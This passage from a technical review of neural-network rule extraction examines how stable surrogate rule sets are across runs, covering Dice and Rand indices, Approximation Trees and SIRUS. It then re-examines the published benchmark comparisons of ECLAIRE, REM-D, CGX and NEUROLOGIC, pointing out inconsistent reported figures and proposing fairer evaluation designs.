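| $x_3 > 0.50$ | 0 | 0.96 | 98% |
| $x_1 > 0.50$, plus "$x_1 \le 0.50$ AND $x_2 > 0.9$" | 0.67 | 0.95 | 95% |

The last rule set is the most similar by the Dice index, even though its predictions differ the most. The difference in the third row is probably the most serious for a reader, because the explanation names a different feature. This is a major change only by the Dice index, by which the harmless shift from 0.50 to 0.51 is also a major change.

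SIRUS avoids that problem by allowing splits only at a few fixed positions, typically the deciles of each feature. It identifies a threshold by its position, such as "the fourth decile of age", so two rules can still match if the decile's value differs slightly between runs. Column generation also uses decile thresholds, which should help its rules recur for the same reason.

Prediction agreement between two surrogates adds little information beyond their fidelity. If each surrogate matches the same network on a share $F$ of samples, they match each other on at least $2F - 1$. With a fidelity of 99%, they agree on at least 98% of samples, even if they use none of the same features.

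The Rand index is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. If two trees divide the samples into $K$ equal groups independently of each other, the expected index is about

$$\frac{1}{K^2} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

The Rand index expected by chance is 0.5 for two equal-sized groups but 0.82 for ten, so a score of 0.85 would indicate good agreement between small trees but be barely above chance for larger ones. Herbinger and colleagues therefore compare only trees with the same number of leaves. This excludes pairs of different sizes, which are often the least stable, so they also report the range of leaf counts.

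How much the number of leaves varied between runs depended on both the algorithm and the task. In one simulation, four tree algorithms each ran 100 times to imitate a model made of many decision trees. One of them, SLIM, produced trees with 8 to 17 leaves, and another, MOB, produced trees with 11 to 15. In a different simulation, where four regions describe the data exactly, SLIM always produced four leaves, while the number for MOB varied widely.

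*AtomEx* (2026) describes a surrogate for image classifiers that sorts parts of a picture into groups, and compares the agreement between runs with a chance baseline. Runs with three different seeds imitated the classifier about equally well, with a fidelity between 97% and 100%, but they could have done so with different groups. For pictures of beagles, 73% of the pixels that two runs both marked as evidence for the class were in matching groups. The chance baseline, which took the second run's groups from another picture, was 29%. For school buses, the figures were 87% and 35%. These percentages exclude pixels that only one run marked as evidence, which is where the runs differed most.

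The size of the explanations also matters, because a very small one has fewer ways to vary. *LogicXGNN* (2025), which extracts rules from networks that process graphs such as molecules, compares methods across random seeds at a similar size of about five to six concepts per class. It also makes sense to report several measures, since no single one captures everything. For LIME, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) separately reports changes in the surrogate's output, in its coefficients and in the ranking of features.

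### Why trees change and how to steady them

Trees change most easily when two splits are almost equally good, as in the example with 100 patients. A surrogate has an advantage over an ordinary classifier here because the network can label as many new samples as we like, and with enough samples, even a small difference between two splits becomes clear.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, turned this idea into a procedure:

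1. Create synthetic samples by adding random noise to real ones, and let the original model label them.
2. Find the best split and its closest competitors.
3. Estimate the probability that a fresh set of synthetic samples would favour a competitor.
4. If this probability is too high, create more samples and repeat. Otherwise, make the split and move on to the next.

For step 3, let $\hat\Delta$ be the difference in quality between two splits, measured on $n$ samples, and let $\sigma^2/n$ be its variance. In a fresh set of the same size, the difference is approximately normally distributed around $\hat\Delta$ with variance $2\sigma^2/n$. The variance doubles because both sets are random. The probability that the order of the two splits reverses is then

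$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}\,|\hat\Delta|}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To bring $p$ down to a tolerated level $\alpha$, the method needs about

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

samples, where $Z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. If 1,000 samples leave a 30% chance of reversal and the tolerance is 10%, the method needs about 6,000. Halving the difference between the splits quadruples the number. When there are several competitors, Zhou and colleagues add up their probabilities.

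In one test of stability, researchers built 100 decision trees to imitate the same random forest, a model that combines many trees. All 100 had the same structure only when the researchers allowed up to a million synthetic samples per split. With limits of 10,000 or 100,000, several structures appeared. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of samples on average, and raising the limit barely changed this, so fidelity to the forest did not show whether the structure was stable.

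A second experiment used answers from 836 people to an 88-question survey to build a short test for severe depression. The most common tree uses at most five questions and appeared in 86 of 100 runs, with up to 500,000 synthetic samples per split.

These results are for random forests, but the procedure needs only a model's predictions, so it would also work for a neural network. Like shuffling, the added noise may produce records of patients who don't exist, and the surrogate may then end up with rules about them.

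Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, proved when more synthetic data will help. If there is a single best threshold, the fitted one approaches it, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For a feature that ranges from $a$ to $b$, they derive an approximate 95% confidence interval of

$$\hat{x} \pm \frac{3(b-a)}{2n}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the fitted threshold. For a feature between 0 and 1, 150 samples would be enough to locate the threshold to within 0.01. The proof assumes that the learner has already chosen the right feature, which is often the harder part.

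If several splits are equally good, the tree keeps switching between them however large $n$ becomes. Lu and Lee call this oscillation. They set aside the case where every possible split is equally good as too rare to matter in practice. But this happens at the first split on XOR, where even a million synthetic samples wouldn't settle the choice. Two genes that carry identical information cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

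Lu and Lee's method fits each split about 100 times on fresh synthetic data and records how often each feature is chosen and how its thresholds are distributed. It then uses the most frequent result. This takes a lot of computation, so they suggest using it only for the top splits that people will read, with an ordinary tree learner for the rest.

SIRUS stabilises rules in another way, by growing a random forest and keeping the rules that appear in the most trees. RuleFit and Node harvest, two older methods that also take rules from many trees, produce quite different lists each time they run on the same data. Bénard and colleagues designed SIRUS to learn from true labels, but researchers could also train it on a network's predictions.

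### The dispute over REM-D

REM-D shows the largest variation in this literature. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran each method five times per dataset, leaving out a different part of the data each time. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the number of rules.

| Dataset | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 3,337 ± 6,281 | 87 ± 16 |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 1,573 ± 2,936 | 48 ± 15 |
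| Breast cancer, tumour type | 71 ± 50 | 30 ± 12 |
| MAGIC | 3,617 ± 6,748 | 396 ± 75 |
| MiniBooNE | 1,183 ± 1,417 | 1,485 ± 132 |
| Letters | 13,144 ± 10,369 | 1,219 ± 71 |

A standard deviation of almost twice the average is close to the maximum possible for five positive numbers, so one run produced most of the rules. If the other four XOR runs were similar to each other, they returned roughly 200 to 500 rules each and the fifth returned about 15,000, which means no run was close to the average of 3,337.

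Shams and colleagues, who developed REM-D, attributed its variation to the networks, whose hidden layers may not be equally easy to translate into rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead attributed it to unstable trees combined with term-wise substitution, because ECLAIRE varied far less in the same experiments. They also compared ECLAIRE's use of several layers to a random forest, which combines many trees to even out their individual errors.

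Suppose each term becomes three rules in one run and four in another. If these counts multiply, a premise with four terms becomes $3^4 = 81$ rules in the first run and $4^4 = 256$ in the second, more than three times as many. ECLAIRE translates the whole premise at once, so going from three rules to four increases its total by only a third.

This explains the size of the variation but not its source. The calculation holds whether the change from three to four comes from the network, the data or the tree learner. ECLAIRE's smaller variation doesn't rule out the networks as the source either, because a method that adds rules would hide differences that REM-D magnifies.

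Leaving out a different part of the data each time can't separate them, since the network changes along with the data. A better experiment would train several networks and extract rules from each one repeatedly, using different samples. If $M$ is the number of rules and $f$ the network, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(M) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(M \mid f)\big] + \text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[M \mid f]\big)$$

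The number of rules can vary between extractions from the same network and between networks. If REM-D's developers are right, the variation between networks should be larger. But this comparison covers only the number of rules, and two runs of ECLAIRE could both return 87 rules with none in common.

### When to report variation instead of removing it

Zhou and colleagues distinguish two uses of a tree. If the tree replaces the original model and makes the decisions itself, it explains those decisions even if its structure is partly due to chance. If people use the tree to learn about the original model, the tree's structure has to be reproducible. The surrogates discussed here serve the second purpose.

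More synthetic data helps when one split is better than the others but the sample was too small to show it. When two splits are equally good, removing the variation hides useful information. Suppose gene A appears in 55 of 100 extractions from the same network and gene B in the other 45, with the same fidelity. With a fixed seed, doctors would see only one of these genes and have no reason to suspect that the other would have done as well. If they see both numbers, they know that they can't tell from the rules which gene the network uses, and that someone should test the network directly, for instance by changing one gene at a time.

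Explanations can correctly differ between networks, because equally accurate networks may rely on different features. If a method returned the same rules for two such networks, it would be stable but wrong about at least one of them.

Researchers can measure this kind of variation without trying to remove it. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares feature attributions from $m$ language models that differ only in the random part of their training. It correlates the attributions $e_i$ of each model with the average of all the others, $\bar{e}_{-i}$:

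$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{corr}\big(e_i,\, \bar{e}_{-i}\big)$$

On a simple task where one word determines the answer, the result was close to a perfect 1. It fell slightly when the words in the training texts were shuffled. The formula would also work for rule sets if $e_i$ recorded how often the rules from network $i$ test each feature.

How much this variation matters depends on what the rules are for. A hospital that uses one network needs the rules for that network, even if retraining would produce different ones. A researcher who wants to learn which genes distinguish two types of tumour should pay more attention to rules that recur across many networks, since a rule that appears in only one may reflect only that network's random starting weights.

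## Which methods do better in published comparisons?

Most claims about which extraction method works best are based on two benchmark studies. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with DeepRED and REM-D in 2021, and Hemker and colleagues compared CGX with ECLAIRE and three black-box rule learners in 2023. The studies share two authors and four datasets, so readers can check one against the other.

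### ECLAIRE against DeepRED and REM-D

In the 2021 study, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran every method five times on each of six datasets, testing on a different fifth of the data each time. "DeepRED" here is a variant that uses C5.0 instead of C4.5. The table shows average fidelity and runtime.

| Dataset | Samples | Features | Units per hidden layer | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Seconds, REM-D | Seconds, ECLAIRE |
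|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1,000 | 10 | 64, 32, 16 | 88.1% | 88.2% | **91.4%** | 116 | 4 |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 1,980 | 1,000 | 128, 16 | 92.3% | 92.3% | **94.7%** | 155 | 61 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 1,695 | 1,004 | 128, 16 | 89.3% | **89.4%** | **89.4%** | 129 | 54 |
| MAGIC | 19,020 | 10 | 64, 32, 16 | 81.0% | 81.1% | **87.4%** | 356 | 58 |
| MiniBooNE | 130,065 | 50 | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 86.4% | 87.3% | **94.6%** | 2,981 | 2,931 |
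| Letters | 20,000 | 16 | 128, 64 | 4.1% | 4.0% | **55.7%** | 1,577 | 473 |

ECLAIRE had the highest fidelity on five datasets and tied with REM-D on the sixth. It also returned fewer rules than REM-D on every dataset except MiniBooNE. The large gaps in the last three rows partly reflect the six-hour time limit, which forced the older methods to use very crude trees. On Letters, the older methods did no better than guessing among 26 classes.

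The paper's claim that ECLAIRE needs orders of magnitude less computing holds only for the XOR dataset. On the other datasets, ECLAIRE was between one and six times as fast as REM-D, and it could use up to six processor threads at once, while REM-D must process the layers in sequence. ECLAIRE also needed more memory than REM-D on the receptor status dataset.

The tie on tumour type is weak evidence, because 91.3% of the patients have the same type and almost any rule set scores close to 90%. The AUC is more informative. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the rare type above a random patient with the common one, so guessing gives 50%. ECLAIRE's rules reached 77.4%, REM-D's 74.5% and the network 88.4%. With standard deviations of 3.7 and 6.6 points over five runs, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

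### CGX against ECLAIRE and three black-box learners

Hemker and colleagues kept four of these datasets, added the FICO credit data, and used networks with the same number and width of layers as in 2021. They again averaged over five runs, each with a new data split and a newly initialised network. C5.0, RIPPER, Bayesian Rule Sets and the pedagogical version of CGX learned from the network's predictions alone. Each cell gives fidelity and the total number of terms.

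| Dataset | C5.0 | RIPPER | Bayesian Rule Sets | ECLAIRE | CGX-ped | CGX-dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0% / 1 | 53.5% / 14 | 91.3% / 81 | 91.4% / 263 | 92.4% / 10 | 92.4% / 10 |
| Receptor status | 89.3% / 72 | 86.5% / 30 | 90.9% / 58 | 94.7% / 138 | 93.7% / 17 | 94.7% / 22 |
| Tumour type | 89.3% / 35 | 86.7% / 35 | 81.7% / 40 | 89.4% / 75 | 89.1% / 28 | 89.6% / 32 |
| MAGIC | 85.4% / 209 | 91.9% / 463 | 84.6% / 24 | 87.4% / 1,513 | 90.4% / 12 | 91.5% / 12 |
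| FICO | 72.7% / 126 | 88.8% / 307 | 84.8% / 18 | 66.5% / 298 | 91.1% / 10 | 92.4% / 13 |

CGX-dec has the highest fidelity, or shares it, on every dataset except MAGIC, where RIPPER is 0.4 points ahead with about 40 times as many terms. The paper's summary is more specific than that. It promises more than 80% fewer terms than the best earlier decompositional methods, fidelity that is 1 to 2% higher, and improved accuracy. Set against ECLAIRE, the paper's own results support only some of this:

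| Dataset | Fewer terms | Change in fidelity (points) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 96% | +1.0 | +4.9 |
| Receptor status | 84% | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| Tumour type | **57%** | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| MAGIC | 99% | +4.1 | −0.2 |
| FICO | 96% | +25.9 | −13.5 |

The reduction in terms is large on tumour type, but below 80%. Fidelity rises by 1 to 2 points on only one dataset, XOR. Accuracy falls on three datasets, which matters little for an explanation but contradicts the claim. Hemker and colleagues are more careful in the abstract in the workshop's proceedings, where they write of "equivalent or improved accuracy and fidelity".

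The smaller gains are also within the noise. A rough standard error for the difference between two averages over five runs, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{5}}$$

This gives an uncertainty of 1.2 points for XOR and 1.8 for tumour type, so the gains of 1.0 and 0.2 points are not evidence of an improvement. For MAGIC the uncertainty is 0.8 points, and the gain of 4.1 is about five times as large. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater because the training sets overlap.

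### Numbers that don't fit together

The FICO row stands out. An explanation for it, and for several other odd entries, comes from a simple constraint. In a task with two classes, whenever the rules and the network disagree about a sample, exactly one of them is right. If $F$ is fidelity, $A_N$ the network's accuracy and $A_R$ the accuracy of the rules, all measured on the same samples, then

$$F + A_N - 1 \;\le\; A_R \;\le\; 1 - |F - A_N|$$

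Hemker and colleagues must have used different networks for XOR from those of 2021, which were right on 96.6% of test points. CGX's rules have a fidelity of 92.4% and an accuracy of 96.7% on XOR, so they disagree with the network they imitate on 7.6% of points. The 2021 networks were wrong on only 3.4% of points. If CGX had imitated them, the network would have been right and the rules wrong on at least 4.2% of points, and the rules' accuracy could not have exceeded 95.8%. For the reported figures to be possible, the networks must have been right at most 95.7% of the time.

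Hemker and colleagues write that they ran all the baselines, but their fidelity and accuracy figures for ECLAIRE match those published in 2021 on all four shared datasets, down to the standard deviations. Extracting rules from new networks would almost certainly have changed these figures. One of the few differences, 392.2 rules on MAGIC instead of 396.2, looks like a typing error, because the later paper's count of 1,513.4 terms still fits the old number of rules. Most likely, the ECLAIRE results come from the earlier paper, and ECLAIRE and CGX were explaining different networks.

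The C5.0 rows match the 2021 results in the same way, except for fidelity on receptor status. The later paper gives 89.3%, which is C5.0's score on tumour type, while the 2021 paper gives 93.0%. The 2021 figure is probably right, because the 2021 networks were 97.9% accurate, and a fidelity of 89.3% to them would be incompatible with the 92.7% accuracy in the same row.

The published fidelity and accuracy figures for ECLAIRE and C5.0 on FICO were probably swapped. ECLAIRE is listed with a fidelity of 66.5% and an accuracy of 84.9%, although the network was right only a little over 70% of the time. Both figures can be true only if ECLAIRE's rules corrected about four fifths of the network's errors and made errors on about 13% of the cases the network got right. C5.0 has the same pattern, with 72.7% and 81.8%. No other method had an accuracy above 71.4% on this task, not even column generation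 trained on the true labels. The 2021 study didn't include FICO, so there is no earlier figure to compare. If the figures were swapped, ECLAIRE's fidelity is 84.9%, and CGX's lead shrinks from 25.9 points to 7.5, which is still much larger than the noise.

The published term count for CGX-dec on MAGIC seems too low. CGX-ped averages 5.0 rules and CGX-dec averages 7.4, but both are listed with an average of 11.6 terms. CGX-dec only adds rules to those of CGX-ped, and every rule needs at least one term, so its true average should be 14 or more. Even with twice the published number of terms, CGX-dec would have 98% fewer than ECLAIRE.

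The earlier paper also has an impossible entry. It lists the MiniBooNE network's accuracy as 97.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same figures it gives for receptor status. With a fidelity of 94.6%, ECLAIRE's rules would have to be at least 92.5% accurate, but the paper reports 91.4%. The network was probably less accurate than stated.

These corrections are inferences from the published numbers. They weaken the comparison of fidelity, since a difference of a point or two could come from differences between the networks. The comparison of size is much more reliable, because different networks are unlikely to explain why one method needs 263 terms on XOR and another needs ten.

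### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

In 2025, Geng and colleagues compared their method NEUROLOGIC with C5.0, ECLAIRE and CGX on XOR, MAGIC and the two breast cancer tasks. They describe five runs per dataset with the original code, but they appear to have reused published results for the three older methods. Their fidelity and size figures for those methods are the same as in the CGX paper, including the doubtful 89.3% fidelity for C5.0 and the 392.2 rules for ECLAIRE, so these figures can't count as a replication.

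Their comparison of rule length also goes wrong. A column headed "average clause length" gives ECLAIRE 263 on XOR, where 87 rules contain 263 terms in total. The real average is 3. NEUROLOGIC's own entries must be true averages, because a total of 6.8 terms could not fill 10.8 rules. Dividing CGX's totals by its number of rules, and multiplying NEUROLOGIC's averages by its own, puts the two on the same footing:

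| Dataset | Fidelity, CGX | Fidelity, NEUROLOGIC | Terms per rule, CGX | Terms per rule, NEUROLOGIC | Total terms, CGX | Total terms, NEUROLOGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 92.4% | 90.3% | 2.9 | 6.8 | 10 | 73 |
| Receptor status | 94.7% | 92.7% | 3.7 | 3.7 | 22 | 21 |
| Tumour type | 89.1% | 92.0% | 5.3 | 2.7 | 28 | 10 |
| MAGIC | 91.5% | 90.8% | 1.6 | 3.6 | 12 | 22 |

NEUROLOGIC's rules are therefore shorter on only one dataset, not on all four as Geng and colleagues report. NEUROLOGIC does seem fast. They give runtimes of 1 to 17 seconds for it, compared with 9 to 463 for CGX. CGX was slowest on the two tasks with about 1,000 features. It took nearly four times as long as ECLAIRE on receptor status, but less than a fifth as long on MAGIC, which has ten features.

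Trieu and Son came closer to an independent test. They ran ECLAIRE, REM-D and DeepRED on their own networks, which had a single hidden layer, and report that the rules from their system, xDNN(ASP), were the most accurate in all five network designs. For one design, the accuracy of ECLAIRE's rules ranged from about 65% to 99.5% across folds. In the 2021 study, which used three hidden layers, the accuracy of ECLAIRE's rules on XOR averaged 91.8%, with a standard deviation of only 2.6 points. One plausible reason for the 65% fold is that, in a network with a single hidden layer, ECLAIRE has no other hidden layer to use if C5.0 fails to translate that layer's rules.

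### What do the hidden layers add?

ECLAIRE's success on XOR was the main argument for using the network's hidden layers. The two studies allow a broader test, because each includes a rule learner both with and without access to those layers. The last column of the next table, also from the 2023 study, compares column generation trained on the true labels with CGX-ped, which learns from the network's predictions. All numbers are fidelity gains in percentage points. The C5.0 column uses the 2021 figures and omits FICO because of the doubtful entries.

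| Dataset | Hidden layers added to C5.0 (ECLAIRE) | Hidden layers added to column generation (CGX-dec) | Network's predictions used instead of true labels (CGX-ped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | +38.4 | 0.0 | +14.4 |
| Receptor status | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| Tumour type | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| MAGIC | +2.0 | +1.1 | +4.7 |
| FICO | – | +1.3 | +4.7 |
| MiniBooNE | +0.5 | – | – |
| Letters | −4.6 | – | – |

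The hidden layers add at most 2 points except on XOR, where they only make up for C5.0's greedy search, which column generation avoids.

The small gains also came with larger rule sets. On MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE used 1,485 rules, compared with 151 for C5.0 alone, and gained half a point of fidelity. Some of that gain may not come from the hidden layers, since ECLAIRE takes a vote among rules from many trees, and voting often helps by itself. A fair control would be a vote among many C5.0 trees trained only on the inputs, but the 2021 study doesn't include one.

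Letters is the exception in the other direction, unless ECLAIRE also uses the input features, which raises its fidelity to 64.7%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tried replacing C5.0 with CART, which raised the black-box version's fidelity by about 25 points, from 60.3% to 85.2%. With CART, using the hidden layers added only 0.1 points, bringing ECLAIRE to 85.3%, or 88.8% with the input features. The rule sets were very large in every case, from about 1,100 rules for the black-box version to 4,800 for the best one.

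Hemker and colleagues argue that the hidden layers help more on difficult tasks, where the network itself is often wrong. They point out that the gain is zero on XOR and largest on FICO. The datasets in between don't fit the pattern well. Networks are nearly always right about receptor status, yet the gain there is twice as large as on tumour type and almost as large as on MAGIC. Five datasets are too few to establish such a trend. A gain above zero is also to be expected, because CGX-dec accepts a new rule only if it raises fidelity on the training samples.

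The last column of the table gives a baseline for the fidelity scores. Rules trained without the network's predictions still matched them on 92.1% of patients for receptor status and 88.5% for tumour type. Training the rules and the network on the same labels was enough to produce most of the agreement. A fidelity of 94.7% is only 2.6 percentage points above the 92.1% baseline.

For people who only want an accurate classifier, results are mixed on whether rules should imitate a network or learn directly from the data. In *NeuroRule* (2026), rule sets that evolved to imitate a network on three clinical benchmarks were usually more accurate than rule sets that evolved directly from the data. With column generation, training on the network's predictions helped only on XOR, raising accuracy from 81.1% to 96.7%. On the other four datasets, rules trained on the true labels were at least as accurate.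 *NeuroRule* also found that its rule sets were more accurate than the network on data unlike the training data. This makes them useful as a replacement for the network but worse as an explanation of it, because they disagree with it on some of those data.

### Can one score rank the methods?

*CORTEX* (2025) compares six rule-based methods on networks with one and two hidden layers and reports that its own method is superior when various aspects are considered together. It also reports that CORTEX has neither the fewest nor the shortest rules and that tree-based methods are more robust. Whether CORTEX is the best method overall therefore depends on how much weight each aspect gets.

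Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, make the weights explicit. Their score for a method is

$$I = \alpha_1 P + \alpha_2 S + \alpha_3 C, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 = 1$$

The three parts are:

- **Predictivity,** $P = 1 - \dfrac{\text{error rate of the rules}}{\text{error rate of a baseline}}$. For classification, the baseline always predicts the most common class.
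- **Stability,** $S$, the Dice-Sørensen index of two rule sets from two separate samples, after sorting each threshold into one of $q$ bins.
- **Simplicity,** $C = \dfrac{\text{terms in the smallest rule set of the comparison}}{\text{terms in this rule set}}$.

Margot and Luta designed the score for stand-alone classifiers and used equal weights. SIRUS scored best on all six regression datasets in their tests. For classification, they name RIPPER as the most interpretable of three methods, but CART scored better than RIPPER on two of the three datasets. They acknowledge that the score treats 100 rules with one term each like a single rule with 100 terms, and that it is meaningful only within the set of methods being compared.

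On the tumour-type dataset, always predicting the common type gives an error rate of 8.7%. The best surrogate, CGX-dec, is wrong on 9.8% of patients, so its predictivity is $1 - 9.8/8.7 = -0.13$. Every other surrogate in the 2023 study scores lower. Margot and Luta say one should use the baseline instead in such a case.

Fidelity is the more suitable first component for an explanation. The ranking must leave out stability because nobody has published the Dice-Sørensen index for these methods, and the seed test measures something else. It therefore combines fidelity, with weight $\alpha$, and simplicity, with weight $1-\alpha$. The last four columns show each method's rank for different values of $\alpha$.

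| Method | Fidelity | Simplicity | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 0.98$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGX-ped | 0.891 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| CGX-dec | 0.896 | 0.86 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C5.0 | 0.893 | 0.79 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| RIPPER | 0.867 | 0.79 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bayesian Rule Sets | 0.817 | 0.69 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| ECLAIRE | 0.894 | 0.37 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

ECLAIRE moves from last place to second although its results don't change. Fidelity varies by only 0.08 between the methods and simplicity by 0.63, so even with equal weights ($\alpha = 0.5$), simplicity almost entirely determines the ranking. CGX-dec overtakes CGX-ped only when fidelity has more than 96% of the weight, and then the order depends on a difference of half a point, much less than the variation between runs.

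The missing stability score could matter just as much. With Margot and Luta's original formula and equal weights, CGX-ped leads CGX-dec by 0.045 before the division by three. The order would reverse if CGX-dec's stability index were 0.05 higher than CGX-ped's. ECLAIRE would need an index 0.64 higher than CGX-dec's to match it.

Adding another method can also change such a ranking. Suppose a seventh method returns a single term that applies to almost no patients. The simplicity score of CGX-ped then falls from 1 to $1/27.8 = 0.04$, and those of the other existing methods shrink in proportion. At $\alpha = 0.5$, ECLAIRE moves above RIPPER and Bayesian Rule Sets, and CGX-dec moves narrowly above CGX-ped. The new method ranks first, since a rule set that finds almost no rare tumours can have a fidelity of about 91% on this dataset.

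### What a fair comparison would look like

Pareto dominance requires no weights. One method dominates another if it is no worse on any criterion and better on at least one. Judged by average fidelity and number of terms, no other method in the 2023 study dominates CGX-dec on any dataset, and CGX-dec dominates ECLAIRE on all five. These results hold even if the FICO columns were swapped or CGX-dec's term count on MAGIC is too low. RIPPER is also undominated on MAGIC because its fidelity is slightly higher. Without weights, however, several methods often remain undominated.

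A dominance check is unreliable when the numbers that go into it are poor, and on tumour type the empty rule set would probably dominate everything else. A benchmark therefore needs to include the empty rule set as a baseline, along with rules trained on the true labels. For a rare class, it should also report the share of the network's positive predictions that the rules reproduce.

All methods should explain the same saved networks and use the same data splits, so that researchers can compare results network by network. This is far more sensitive than comparing averages. For example, one method might have a fidelity of 96, 92, 88, 94 and 90% on five networks, and another might be exactly one point lower on each. The averages are 92 and 91% with standard deviations of 3.2 points, so the difference looks like noise, even though the first method scored higher on every network. Five networks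 are very few, however. Müller and colleagues trained 50 per dataset to test CFIRE.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tuned ECLAIRE for performance, so its 1,513-term rule set on MAGIC isn't the smallest it can produce. A better design would compare methods at the same size, using each one's most faithful rule set with at most 10, 20 and 50 terms. This would probably narrow the gap in size, but ECLAIRE seems unlikely to come out ahead on MAGIC, because CGX also has higher fidelity there and a smaller ECLAIRE rule set would tend to be even less faithful.

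Tuning should use separate validation samples, which the 2021 study didn't do, and it should aim at fidelity. In *From MLPs to Logic* (July 2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie extracted 14 rules from a network that classifies breast tumours, then tested removing some of them. Removing three raised the rules' accuracy from 89 to 92%, close to the network's 94%, and they eventually kept only four. Choosing rules by accuracy makes sense for a classifier, but in an explanation it could remove a rule that lowers accuracy because it describes a mistake the network makes.

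**One change at a time.** CGX differs from ECLAIRE in its rule learner and also in how it uses the hidden layers, so a comparison of the two can't tell which change matters. A cleaner experiment would run four methods on the same networks:

| | Inputs only | ECLAIRE's use of hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| **C5.0** | black-box C5.0 | ECLAIRE |
| **Column generation** | CGX-ped | not in either study |

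ECLAIRE can use any rule learner, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues mention column generation as a candidate. They used C5.0 to keep the comparison with REM-D and DeepRED fair. Testing ECLAIRE with column generation would show whether using the hidden layers still helps when the rule learner is not a greedy tree.
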